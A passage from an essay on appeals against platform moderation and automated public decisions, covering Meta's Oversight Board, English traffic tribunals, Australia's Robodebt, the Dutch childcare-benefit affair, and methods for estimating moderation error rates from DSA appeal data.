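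The Board also examined cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users extra reviews before Meta removes their posts. It criticised the delays, which had left some posts that broke the rules up for weeks or months. After the Board made 32 recommendations, Meta reported that it had cut review time by 96% for 90% of the reviews opened in the first half of 2023, compared with the previous half-year.

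One of the claimed successes turned out to be incomplete. The Board had asked Meta to let users explain in an appeal that, for instance, a post was satire or raised awareness of hate speech. Meta added a way to give context, and in February 2024, 80% of users who appealed against removals for hateful conduct used it. The Board says the option now covers appeals under all of Meta's content rules. Yet the European Commission objected in October 2025 that appeal forms did not seem to let users give reasons or evidence, and in its own account ruling the Board still asks for written reasons. The option may have let users choose a category but not explain themselves, or it may not have covered banned accounts.

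Meta has also refused requests that would let outsiders judge its accuracy. After Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked it to publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rule on violent threats, but Meta did not. Political posts remain a problem. According to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, the Board criticised Meta in October 2026 for removing content linked to the American "No Kings" protests and to Brazil's election, and Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals.

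Several of the Board's recommendations have reached far more people than it could help one at a time, although Meta might have made some of the recommended changes anyway. On balance, this weakens the objection that the Board hears too few cases, but the objection still holds against anyone who presents the Board as a remedy for people like Joana.

### Meta's money and permission

The trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but it doesn't oblige Meta to keep paying. In 2024 Meta added $30 million to fund the Board through 2027. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, later announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that funding would last through 2028, but he didn't give an amount.

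Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told board members that it might stop paying after 2028. Meta and the board were negotiating a compromise. One option was for the board's trust to set up a new body that would do similar work for other technology companies.

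A board that depends on one company for its next budget has a reason to avoid angering that company. There is no direct evidence that this has influenced a ruling, and the Board has often overturned Meta's decisions. The pressure may have more effect on what the Board doesn't demand, but that is almost impossible to observe from outside.

Meta controls which kinds of cases the Board can hear. Users had complained to Board members about lost accounts since 2020, but the Board couldn't hear their appeals. In Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, Carozza said the Board had been discussing account cases with Meta for "well over a year" before the pilot. He couldn't say whether users would ever get an appeals process for suspensions. Platformer's sources say Meta has been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. If that continues, the Board may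 have few account cases to decide, however many people want its help.

Meta could remove much of this difficulty by committing to fund the Board for, say, ten years and to let it choose a fixed number of contested bans to review each year. Meta could still reject the Board's recommendations, but it would no longer decide which bans the Board may examine.

### An elected committee and government appointees

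Wikipedia's English edition and India's government have tried other ways of choosing who decides.

| | Oversight Board | Arbitration Committee | Grievance Appellate Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts on fixed terms | Volunteers elected by Wikipedia's editors | Appointees of India's government |
| Cases | A few, from user appeals and Meta's referrals | A few, from requests by editors | Any appeal that meets the rules |
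| Ruling binds | Meta, on the case before it | Editors and administrators | The platform |
| Who can widen its powers | Meta and the Board, by agreement | Editors, by vote | The government |

The Arbitration Committee makes the final decision in serious disputes about Wikipedia editors' conduct, and it can ban editors from the site or from a topic. It doesn't decide what an article should say. It opens only a handful of full cases in most years because administrators and community discussions settle most disputes first. Editors complain that cases are slow and that the committee's volunteer members deliberate in private. Committee elections also favour candidates whom experienced editors already know, so a newcomer in a dispute with a popular editor may doubt that the committee is neutral.

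But being elected can give a committee authority over the organisation that runs the site. In 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, banned an administrator known as Fram for a year on evidence it didn't publish. After editors protested, the committee reviewed the case and lifted the ban, but did not restore his administrator's powers. Meta's users have no comparable way to force the Oversight Board to take a case.

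India's Grievance Appellate Committees began taking appeals in 2023, under an amendment to the country's internet rules. Users who are unhappy with a platform's grievance officer have 30 days to appeal, free of charge, and the committee should try to decide within another 30. The platform must comply with the decision. Joana would find such a committee far more accessible than the Oversight Board, which chooses cases for their wider importance.

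Digital rights groups object that the government appoints the members. Governments also ask platforms to remove posts, including criticism of themselves, so a user whose post offended a minister may have to appeal to people the government chose. This hardly matters in a dispute over a caption about bees, but for political speech, government appointment could be worse than depending on Meta's money, since a company usually has less reason than a government to silence the government's critics.

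## Appealing to public tribunals and courts

A public tribunal hears appeals against decisions by public authorities. It works much like a court, but people can usually manage without a lawyer. Unlike a settlement body under the Digital Services Act, it can make a binding decision to cancel a sanction. Its members don't work for the authority, and they must give reasons for their decisions. Joana has no such tribunal because her dispute is with a company, but a driver who gets a camera fine from an English council can appeal to one.

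### Camera fines in England

English councils fine drivers for parking, for using bus lanes and for "moving traffic" contraventions such as banned turns. Officers on foot issue most parking fines. Councils generally use cameras to detect bus-lane and moving-traffic contraventions, and send those fines by post. They may also use cameras for parking in a few places, such as outside schools.

Someone who finds a ticket on the windscreen can send the council an informal challenge. If that fails, the council sends the vehicle's owner a formal notice, and the owner has 28 days to make a formal representation. Camera fines have no informal stage because the posted letter is the formal notice. The council has 56 days to answer a representation and must cancel the fine if it misses the deadline. If it rejects the representation, the owner has another 28 days to appeal to an independent adjudicator.

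Very few fines reach a tribunal. In the year to June 2026, Dover District Council issued 12,895 fines of all kinds, cancelled 430 at the informal stage and faced 11 tribunal appeals, or about one for every 1,200 fines. Adjudicators allowed four of the appeals.

The discount for early payment probably explains part of this. An appeal costs nothing, but councils halve the fine for people who pay promptly, and a driver who goes to the tribunal normally loses the discount. A driver with a £70 fine can pay £35 now or risk paying £70 later, so appealing saves money on average only if the driver has more than a 50% chance of winning. A driver with a 40% chance is better off paying, unless the principle matters to them.

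Appeals from Wales and from England outside London go to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal. Its adjudicators are lawyers who work part-time, and the Lord Chancellor must consent to their appointment. The councils whose fines they judge also pay for the tribunal, through a joint committee of more than 300 authorities. Meta's funding of the Oversight Board raises a similar concern about independence, but the law requires councils to provide for independent adjudication, so a council that dislikes a ruling can't threaten to close the tribunal.

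According to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), drivers won 7,152 appeals that year and lost 10,029, a success rate of 42%. Councils did not contest 4,831 of the appeals that drivers won, and drivers withdrew another 337 appeals. In the remaining cases, adjudicators ruled for the driver 19% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the types of fine that councils can issue by camera, although the parking figures also include tickets from officers.

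| Type of fine | Council gave way | Adjudicator ruled for the driver | Adjudicator ruled for the council | Driver's success rate before an adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2,064 | 1,455 | 5,198 | 22% |
| Bus lane | 866 | 294 | 1,564 | 16% |
| Moving traffic | 321 | 210 | 984 | 18% |
| All types, including road charges | 4,831 | 2,321 | 9,692 | 19% |

The report's figures by type add up to 470 more successful appeals than its overall total, but using them would barely change the rates. The report also includes 1,070 cases that the two sides settled, which appear in neither column.

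Councils conceded three-quarters of the bus-lane appeals that drivers won. In some cases, the driver had only just produced the decisive document, such as proof of having sold the car. In others, the council may not have looked at the file properly until the tribunal was about to. The statistics don't separate the two, although the first kind of case reflects well on the council and the second suggests that its own review of the representation was poor.

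An adjudicator's power is strong but narrow. In an appeal against a council in Wales, a firm said that its vehicle had broken down and that charging a battery pack had taken 12 hours. The adjudicator thought this was only mitigation and could not reduce the £50 penalty or cancel it out of sympathy. A council can cancel a penalty out of sympathy, so a driver with mitigating circumstances but no legal defence is better off explaining them to the council. An adjudicator who finds compelling reasons can send the case back for the council to reconsider.

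After an adjudicator's decision, a driver can ask another adjudicator for a limited review and then apply to the High Court for judicial review. The court considers only whether the decision was unlawful, unreasonable or procedurally unfair. One woman had parked where she wasn't allowed to when her key fob battery failed. She pursued her case until March 2026, when the court found that she had no prospect of success.

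London has separate adjudicators for fines from its councils, called the Environment and Traffic Adjudicators. Their *Annual Report 2024–2025* lists number-plate cloning as a recurring issue. Cloning is hard for any camera system to catch because the software may read the plate correctly even though the car belongs to somebody else.

In a Nottingham bus-lane case, the council had video of a private-hire car, and the driver agreed that he had used the lane but said that his car was exempt. The adjudicator held that he had to prove the exemption on the balance of probabilities, and he lost because he never produced the vehicle's licence for that date. Putting that burden on him seems fair, because the council had already proved that the car was in the lane and he was best placed to have the licence. Australia's welfare department, by contrast, made people disprove an accusation for which it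 had no comparable evidence.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, began as a pilot in 2015, and the government introduced the online system in September 2016. Many recipients with part-time or casual work reported their earnings every fortnight, and the department paid them less in fortnights when they earned more. The tax office held earnings figures from employers, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the software spread each figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

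In an example with simplified benefit rules, a student's full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then has no job for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each, or $6,500 in total.

Her income for the year is $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. The software therefore treats her as having earned $800 in every fortnight on benefits, and at that income she would have been entitled to:

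$500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150

Over 13 fortnights that makes $1,950, so the software calculates an overpayment of $4,550. The department also presumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee". The student gets a bill for $5,005, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging would have given exactly the right result if she had earned $800 every fortnight. The total would also have been right if she had claimed throughout and earned $200 one fortnight and $1,000 the next, because averaging would have reduced her benefit too much in one fortnight and too little in the other. The false debts are largest for people who claimed only while they were out of work, which is when people are supposed to claim. An official who tested the method on steady earners could have thought it worked well.

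In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's in-house lawyers advised that the department needed to use the income people actually received each fortnight and that averaging income didn't fit the legislation. The government went ahead without changing the law.

### The reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but a compliance officer then examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department used the mismatch itself as the evidence of a debt, rather than as a reason to investigate.

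The department gave people an income figure and left them to disprove it. If someone didn't reply, or gave an explanation the department thought unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. It then took money from their current benefits, sent debt collectors or seized their tax refunds.

Many letters were hard to answer because they didn't identify why or how the debt had arisen and, for some periods, had no contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department wanted payslips and bank statements, but a casual worker might need payslips from a café that had closed years before. The department had powers to obtain information from employers but stopped using them, which left people to find evidence that the department could have obtained more easily.

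### 431 rulings against averaging

People who received a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set one debt aside. He had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an averaged figure could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

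Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the department lost on this point in roughly four out of five cases.

The rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the scheme carried on for everyone else. These were first-tier decisions, made in private and never published. Either side could ask for a second hearing at the tribunal's upper tier, which usually published its decisions. The department never asked for one after losing a case on averaging. Its lawyers reviewed the rulings and found no error of law to challenge. According to Kyrou, one official recommendation in May 2018 gave a more candid reason not to appeal: it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

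If the department's lawyers could find no legal error in the tribunal decisions against averaging, it should have stopped using the method. Instead, it reasoned that it could continue because some tribunal members still accepted averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Tribunal members hearing later cases might never have learned that colleagues had already rejected the method, because the department withheld the adverse rulings from them despite its duty as a government litigant to disclose them.

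The department's secretary had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about these. Even the manager of the appeals branch had not read the key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, but that is only about 33 per person. The branch only needed to sort its defeats by reason, not read every decision.

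Most of the scheme's reviews came after the first warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts about 220,000 reviews of recipients before 2017 and almost 929,000 in the phases that started in early 2017 and October 2018. About 81% of the reviews therefore belonged to phases that began around the time of Carney's ruling or later, though not every review led to a debt.

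### From the Federal Court to compensation

The scheme collapsed when the dispute reached a court that sat in public. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund had been taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging, sued in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared by consent that her debt had no valid basis. The order covered only her debt and was made without a contested trial, although the government later described it as a finding that the whole scheme was unlawful. But every debt that relied on averaging alone had the same defect, and the case had made it public. The government stopped raising such debts in the month of the order and ended the scheme in mid-2020.

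The order came 32 months after Carney's ruling. Its legal reasoning added little to his, so the secrecy of the early rulings and the department's refusal to act on them best explain the delay.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it had caused at least three known suicides. The commission recommended that the welfare agency identify rulings that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those rulings. It also recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear route to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle,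 but rejected a closing proposal to end Cabinet documents' special exemption from freedom-of-information law.

In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then uncovered evidence the claimants hadn't seen, and they appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, bringing its total costs to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

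A federal judge approved the second settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. Payment was due before the end of 2026, and the government promised a law to exempt it from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without such a law, compensation for a false welfare debt could have reduced a claimant's welfare payments. The class action's funder has gone to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

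### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

Tribunal members in Australia interpreted the law correctly, but the department ignored their decisions. The Dutch tax authority followed the country's highest appeal body, which for years interpreted the law too harshly.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance from the tax authority and pay part of the cost themselves. The judicial division of the Council of State, the final court for these disputes, interpreted the rules to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid the full cost lost the entire benefit for the period. The authority then had to reclaim all of it.

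Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,700. Under the strict reading, the parent owes the full €10,000 because of the €300 shortfall. If the benefit were instead proportional to the costs actually paid, the parent would keep 97.5% of it and owe €250, one-fortieth as much.

The software played a smaller part in the affair than people often suggest when they say an algorithm wrongly accused parents of fraud. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official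 received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

Officials asked parents for documents, judged them insufficient, halted payments and demanded the money back. The model did not stop benefits or set the amount of a debt. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which could deny them an affordable repayment plan. Some well-known cases began with officials' suspicions about a childminding agency in Eindhoven, not with the model's score. Officials stopped the benefits of families who used the agency, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of those families.

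Humans decided the parents' cases, but they applied a rule that turned small gaps in the paperwork into ruinous debts. Biased selection made some parents more likely to face that rule. A better model would have spread the checks more fairly, but each parent who failed one would still have owed the full amount.

Appeals should have remedied the harsh rule. But the Council of State had the last word, so its interpretation guided the tax authority and the lower courts. That interpretation was mistaken, and the normal working of precedent applied it everywhere.

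The Council changed course on 23 October 2019. It ruled that parents who had paid part of the cost could be entitled to a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the tax authority could reduce a repayment demand after weighing its consequences for the family. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions in the meantime, so it is hard to argue that the law had left the judges no choice before. The Council could have looked earlier for the flexibility it later found in the same wording, although its earlier rulings could be defended on the grounds that the wording was strict and that judges should leave policy to Parliament.

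In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts along with ministers, Parliament and the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The Council's judicial division then reviewed its own record and concluded in a November 2021 report that it had kept to the strict line for too long and should have changed it sooner. Its chair apologised to the parents. Final courts rarely do this, and it is useful because nobody above them can reverse their mistakes. But the apology came two years after the division dropped that line, and by then many families had been in debt for much longer.

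### When individual rulings correct a system

An appeal decision normally settles one person's case. Whether it also helps people who never appealed depends on what happens to the decision afterwards. Australia's reforms illustrate this well because their designers were responding to Robodebt. The table draws on a speech by Kyrou, president of the old tribunal, describing the 2023 bill for a new Administrative Review Tribunal. He gave the speech before the bill passed, so the final law may differ in detail.

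| Weakness under Robodebt | Remedy in the bill |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside saw the first-tier rulings | The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications |
| Members could reach opposite results on the same method | A senior panel can issue guidance that other members usually have to consider |
| The department stayed away from the hearing | The tribunal can compel an agency to attend |
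| Nobody responsible saw the pattern of defeats | The tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies |

The bill also brought back the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, as Robodebt was starting. The council can inquire into systemic problems, and its reports go to Parliament.

Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle. Agencies have a strong incentive to do this, because settling means giving up one debt, while losing a published test case may end the whole scheme. The government used this tactic in 2019, when Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court and the department recalculated the debt as zero before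 the judge could rule on averaging.

A duty to appeal or comply would close most of this gap. An agency that lost on a point of law would have a fixed time to appeal to a higher body. If it didn't, it would have to apply the ruling to every similar case, including those of people who never complained. A single tribunal member can be wrong, and 114 decisions did go the department's way, so an agency might reasonably dispute a ruling. But it would have to do so by appealing, and couldn't accept 431 defeats in private and carry on. To prevent tactical settlements, the tribunal would also need the power to decide the legal question after the agency had paid off the individual, if other people had the same problem.

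English council fines have some of these features. Adjudicators are bound by High Court interpretations, and since March 2024 they have run a public website of important rulings, which now has 81 cases. By the 2025–26 report, the site had attracted about 8,000 users, less than a third of the number of appeals the tribunal receives in a year. Publishing a ruling doesn't cancel other people's fines, though. If an adjudicator finds a bus lane sign unlawful, the driver who appealed gets the fine cancelled, but hundreds of others may have paid £35 for passing the same sign.

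Someone has to group the council's lost appeals by cause and count them. Suppose drivers normally win 20% of the appeals that adjudicators decide. If ten drivers appeal over one camera and six win, the chance of at least that many wins by luck is about 0.6%, so the council should inspect the sign there. If 1,000 cameras each had ten appeals, luck alone would produce about six false alarms, which is a manageable number of site visits.

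Counting the tax authority's defeats in court would not have exposed the problem in the Dutch affair, because the parents kept losing and the authority's record would have looked excellent. When a court is the source of the error, the warning signs are elsewhere, such as in debts far larger than the mistake behind them or in an ombudsman's criticism of rulings that the court considers settled. The final court needs someone whose job is to present such evidence to its judges.

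Most councils receive too few tribunal appeals to reveal a fault at any one place. Dover had only 11 in a year. It could learn more from its 430 cancelled fines, but when someone asked for a breakdown of challenges by type of contravention, the council replied that it didn't hold one.

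## Measuring errors and delay

Dover's council cancelled 430 of its 12,895 fines (3.3%) at the informal stage, but its true error rate could be lower or higher. Some of the cancelled fines may have been correct, because a council can cancel a fine out of sympathy. Other drivers will have paid £35 for fines they didn't owe. Platforms' appeal figures have the same problem.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

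Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 6,000 of those, a reversal rate of 30%. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 0.6% of all removals were wrong. Nobody has looked again at the other 980,000, so the true error rate is unknown.

The error rate across all removals depends heavily on how many wrongly sanctioned users appeal. If half of them do, and the reviewers recognise every one, the platform made 12,000 mistakes, an error rate of 1.2%. If only one in ten appeals, it made 60,000, or 6%. The reversal rate is 30% in both cases. People who broke no rule are probably keener to appeal than people who did, so 30% is likely far too high an estimate for all removals.

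Reviewers also make mistakes, so some reversals are wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 appellants broke no rule, and reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly both for them and for the appellants who did break a rule. Reviewers will then restore 4,500 posts that followed the rules and 1,500 that broke them. The total is also 6,000 reversals, but only 4,500 corrected a mistake, which lowers the minimum error rate to 0.45%.

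Other reversals are justified but don't show that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. A platform may restore a post as a favour to a good customer, or because it has since relaxed the rule. If Joana wins by producing the receipt for her phone, the reviewer will have lifted a wrongful sanction, but the software didn't have access to the receipt when it made the first decision.

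These differences may help explain why reversal rates vary so much. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result, or 39.1%. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% and YouTube 9.6%. Marketplaces may have such high rates partly because a seller can win by uploading a missing safety certificate, even if the removal was right at the time. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes.

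Success rates also depend on whether the user wants content restored or removed. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms handle reports of illegal content. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the Commission, Arimont (2026) reports that 24% of the internal complaints in the test succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. A platform may readily restore users' own posts but rarely reconsider its refusals to delete other people's, and a single overall rate would hide that difference.

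The DSA makes platforms publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. These come closer to an error rate than the reversal rate does, though Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". The usual way to measure accuracy is to draw a random sample of decisions, appealed or not, and have experts judge them again. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about one removal in ten was wrong. It also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but only the first shows how likely it is that a removed post was removed wrongly.

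If the platform in the example also got one removal in ten wrong, it would have made 100,000 mistakes. Its 6,000 reversals would have corrected at most 6% of them.

An internal audit misses the same kind of error as an internal appeal. Auditors trained to read "killed the old queen" as a threat will count Joana's removal as correct. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back from appeal.

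### What the appeal records can prove

Agarwal and colleagues propose a check that needs no audit. They treat reversals as a minimum count of mistakes rather than an estimate of the total, so it doesn't matter that appellants are untypical. If few people appeal, the minimum will still be valid but far below the true number.

Let D be the number of removals in a defined group and R the number of those that the platform later reverses. Let ε be the share of reversals that didn't correct a genuine mistake, and b the error rate that the platform's own target allows. At least (1 − ε)R removals were wrong, so the platform has missed its target if

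(1 − ε)R / D > b

In the paper's illustration, a platform with a target of 97% precision (b = 3%) reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals, or 4.7%. The platform has met its target only if at least 36.2% of those reversals weren't genuine. The paper recommends publishing this break-even value so that nobody has to claim to know ε.

A narrow margin is much less convincing. With 6,000 reversals, the proven minimum error rate is 0.6%, above the 0.5% permitted by a 99.5% target, but the break-even value is only 16.7%. If a quarter of the reversals were mistakes, as with the reviewers described above, the proven minimum would fall to 0.45%, and the appeal records would no longer prove that the platform missed its target, though it might still have done so.

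The check can give an early warning because the count of reversals can only rise. A platform that will eventually have 47,000 reversals passes the permitted 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, while one that will have 150,000 passes it at 20%.

The method depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Every counted reversal belongs to the group of removals in D | Counting all reversals made in March, including those of February's removals |
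| Each removal counts once | Duplicate appeals over one post |
| The reviewer used the same evidence, rule and standard | A new document, a changed policy, or a habit of restoring posts when in doubt |
| Reviewers can recognise a genuine mistake | More mistaken reversals than ε allows for |
| The platform fixed the target beforehand, for this group | A target that was only an aspiration or a long-run average |

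The third assumption excludes new evidence such as Joana's receipt, so it leaves out many of the mistakes that only the user can reveal, even though appeals are especially good at finding them. Once Meta adds its text box and attachments, more of its reversals may rest on new evidence and fall outside the check.

The group of decisions being measured also has to be narrow, covering for example one policy, one language and one period. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million unpaid posts and other items removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, including 10.9 million for spam and about 683,000 for violence and incitement. If 1% of the spam removals and 20% of the violence and incitement removals were wrong, the combined error rate would be 2.1%, which would hide the much higher rate for violence and incitement.

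The check can show that a platform missed its target, but not that the platform met it. A platform can avoid a bad result by granting fewer appeals or choosing a lax target. If it lets users contest only 2% of its removals, reversals can't exceed 2% of removals, so the check can't detect a breach of a 3% limit. Agarwal and colleagues want such results labelled "uninformative" rather than clean.

The authors prove that adding an audit to the check does not make its alarm useful for judging moderation quality. The analyst would take the highest error rate within the audit's margin of error and raise the alarm if reversals exceeded it. If the audit puts the error rate at between 4% and 6%, then 47,000 reversals per million (4.7%) raise no alarm, even though the platform has missed its 3% target. If moderation gets worse and the audit correctly records 10%, the threshold rises too. An alarm would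 therefore indicate a fault in the audit or the records, not poor moderation.

A similar calculation works for missed violations. Suppose a platform correctly removes 1,000,000 posts on its own and another 140,000 only after users report them. It caught at most 87.7% of the violations by itself. The first number has to include posts removed by all of the platform's own methods, or the percentage will be too low.

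This is all theory by Meta employees, who haven't tested it on any company's records. The law is also an obstacle. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy figures, and the Commission's reporting template calls for the method, but neither requires a platform to set a target in advance or defines "accuracy". A platform may define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and can then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

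### Reading the Commission's 165 million appeals

The European Commission reported that users appealed 165 million decisions in the two years since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Its press release of 17 February 2026 doesn't give exact dates for that period. It also omits the total number of decisions, so even a minimum error rate can't be calculated from it. Fifty million reversals would be 1% of 5 billion decisions, but only 0.25% of 20 billion. The public database is a poor substitute for the missing total because most of its entries concern product listings.

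PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time. A Commission spokesperson presented these figures as the opposite of censorship. They show that about 5.6 million pieces of content were restored, but not how many were wrongly removed and never restored.

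Better records exist for the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight social media platforms with the 630 million statements those platforms sent to the database. Maynard's 17.7 million reversals include SHEIN and Amazon, which that total excludes. Dividing his figure by the total gives 2.8%, but this isn't a sound reversal rate because the two figures cover different platforms.

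The calculation is more reasonable for one platform at a time. The table combines the two sources. The minimum error rate assumes that every reversal was right, and is shown as a range because each platform's report and database entries give different totals. The last column is the platform's own estimate of the share of automated removals that were wrong.

| Platform | Complaints | Reversal rate | Minimum error rate | Platform's own estimate |
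|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 2.8–4.2% | 2.4% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 0.9–1.3% | 13.7% for users' content, 3.7% for adverts |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% | 0.1–0.6% | 6% |

TikTok reversed the largest share of complaints of the three platforms, nearly five times YouTube's, yet it reports by far the lowest error rate. These error rates are the platforms' own estimates, and nobody has independently checked them. YouTube's figures look odd because it reported that its automated systems caught only 0.15% of violations in users' content, compared with 99.96% in adverts.

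YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it receives many hopeless appeals. According to Maynard, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so that number would also be high if its reviewers were too strict.

TikTok's minimum is higher than its own estimate, perhaps because the two cover different decisions. The estimate covers only automated removals, while users can also appeal against decisions by staff, and some of the reversals may concern removals from before July. Using the larger of TikTok's two totals, the minimum would no longer exceed the estimate if just 13% of the reversals weren't genuine. Agarwal and colleagues say that mismatched records are the most likely explanation for any such result. TikTok hadn't committed to 2.4% in advance, so it hasn't missed a target.

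A company's figures may not be comparable with its earlier ones. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but its figure for the second half, reported in the common template, was 91.8%. The drop is at least as likely to come from a difference in what was measured as from worse moderation.

For Snapchat, the minimum depends almost entirely on which total one uses. Its report lists 19.8 million actions, but the database has 2.45 million statements. Trujillo and colleagues found similar substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms, and they can't establish which source is more accurate.

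Maynard also finds that outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in that half-year. He suggests that the cases that reach that stage may be stronger, or that platforms judge their own decisions too generously. Default decisions probably explain much of the high rate, since Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026 gives a rate of 59% for cases it reviewed and 88% when defaults are included.

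### How long each stage takes

Joana can use the legal limit to work out when she can complain that a decision is late, and the achieved time to estimate how long the decision will take. The dash marks a legal limit with no matching figure for achieved time.

| Stage | Limit | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Platform acts on a report of illegal content | No fixed number of days | Facebook in the EU: median of 9.2 hours |
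| Platform decides an internal appeal | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | Two Meta users waited minutes and a week; each platform must publish its median |
| Settlement body rules | 90 days, or up to 180 for a highly complex case | Appeals Centre Europe: 65 days on average, ranging from two weeks to three months |
| Oversight Board rules | Its own rules, with a faster track for urgent cases | First account case: at least 155 days after the ban |
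| English council answers a formal challenge, before any tribunal appeal | 56 days, or it must cancel the fine | – |
| Court rules | No general limit | Uber drivers: first ruling in 2021, appeal ruling in April 2023 |

The council's time limit is the only one in the table where the user wins the case if the organisation misses it. A platform that takes three months to decide an internal appeal may breach its duty to be timely, but the sanction stays in place.

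The 65-day average is well within the legal limit, but it is a long time for a small business and comes on top of any internal appeal. It is also longer than Appeals Centre Europe's first report suggested. *Transparency Report* (2025) said that the average had already fallen to "a few weeks". The Centre then received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and suspended accounts became the largest category. Most suspension cases have to wait the full 30 days that the platform has to send the content.

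By the end of March 2026 the Centre had decided 10,285 of the year's 12,400 eligible disputes. If the other 2,100 or so were all still open, the Centre would need about 75 days to decide them at the year's average pace.

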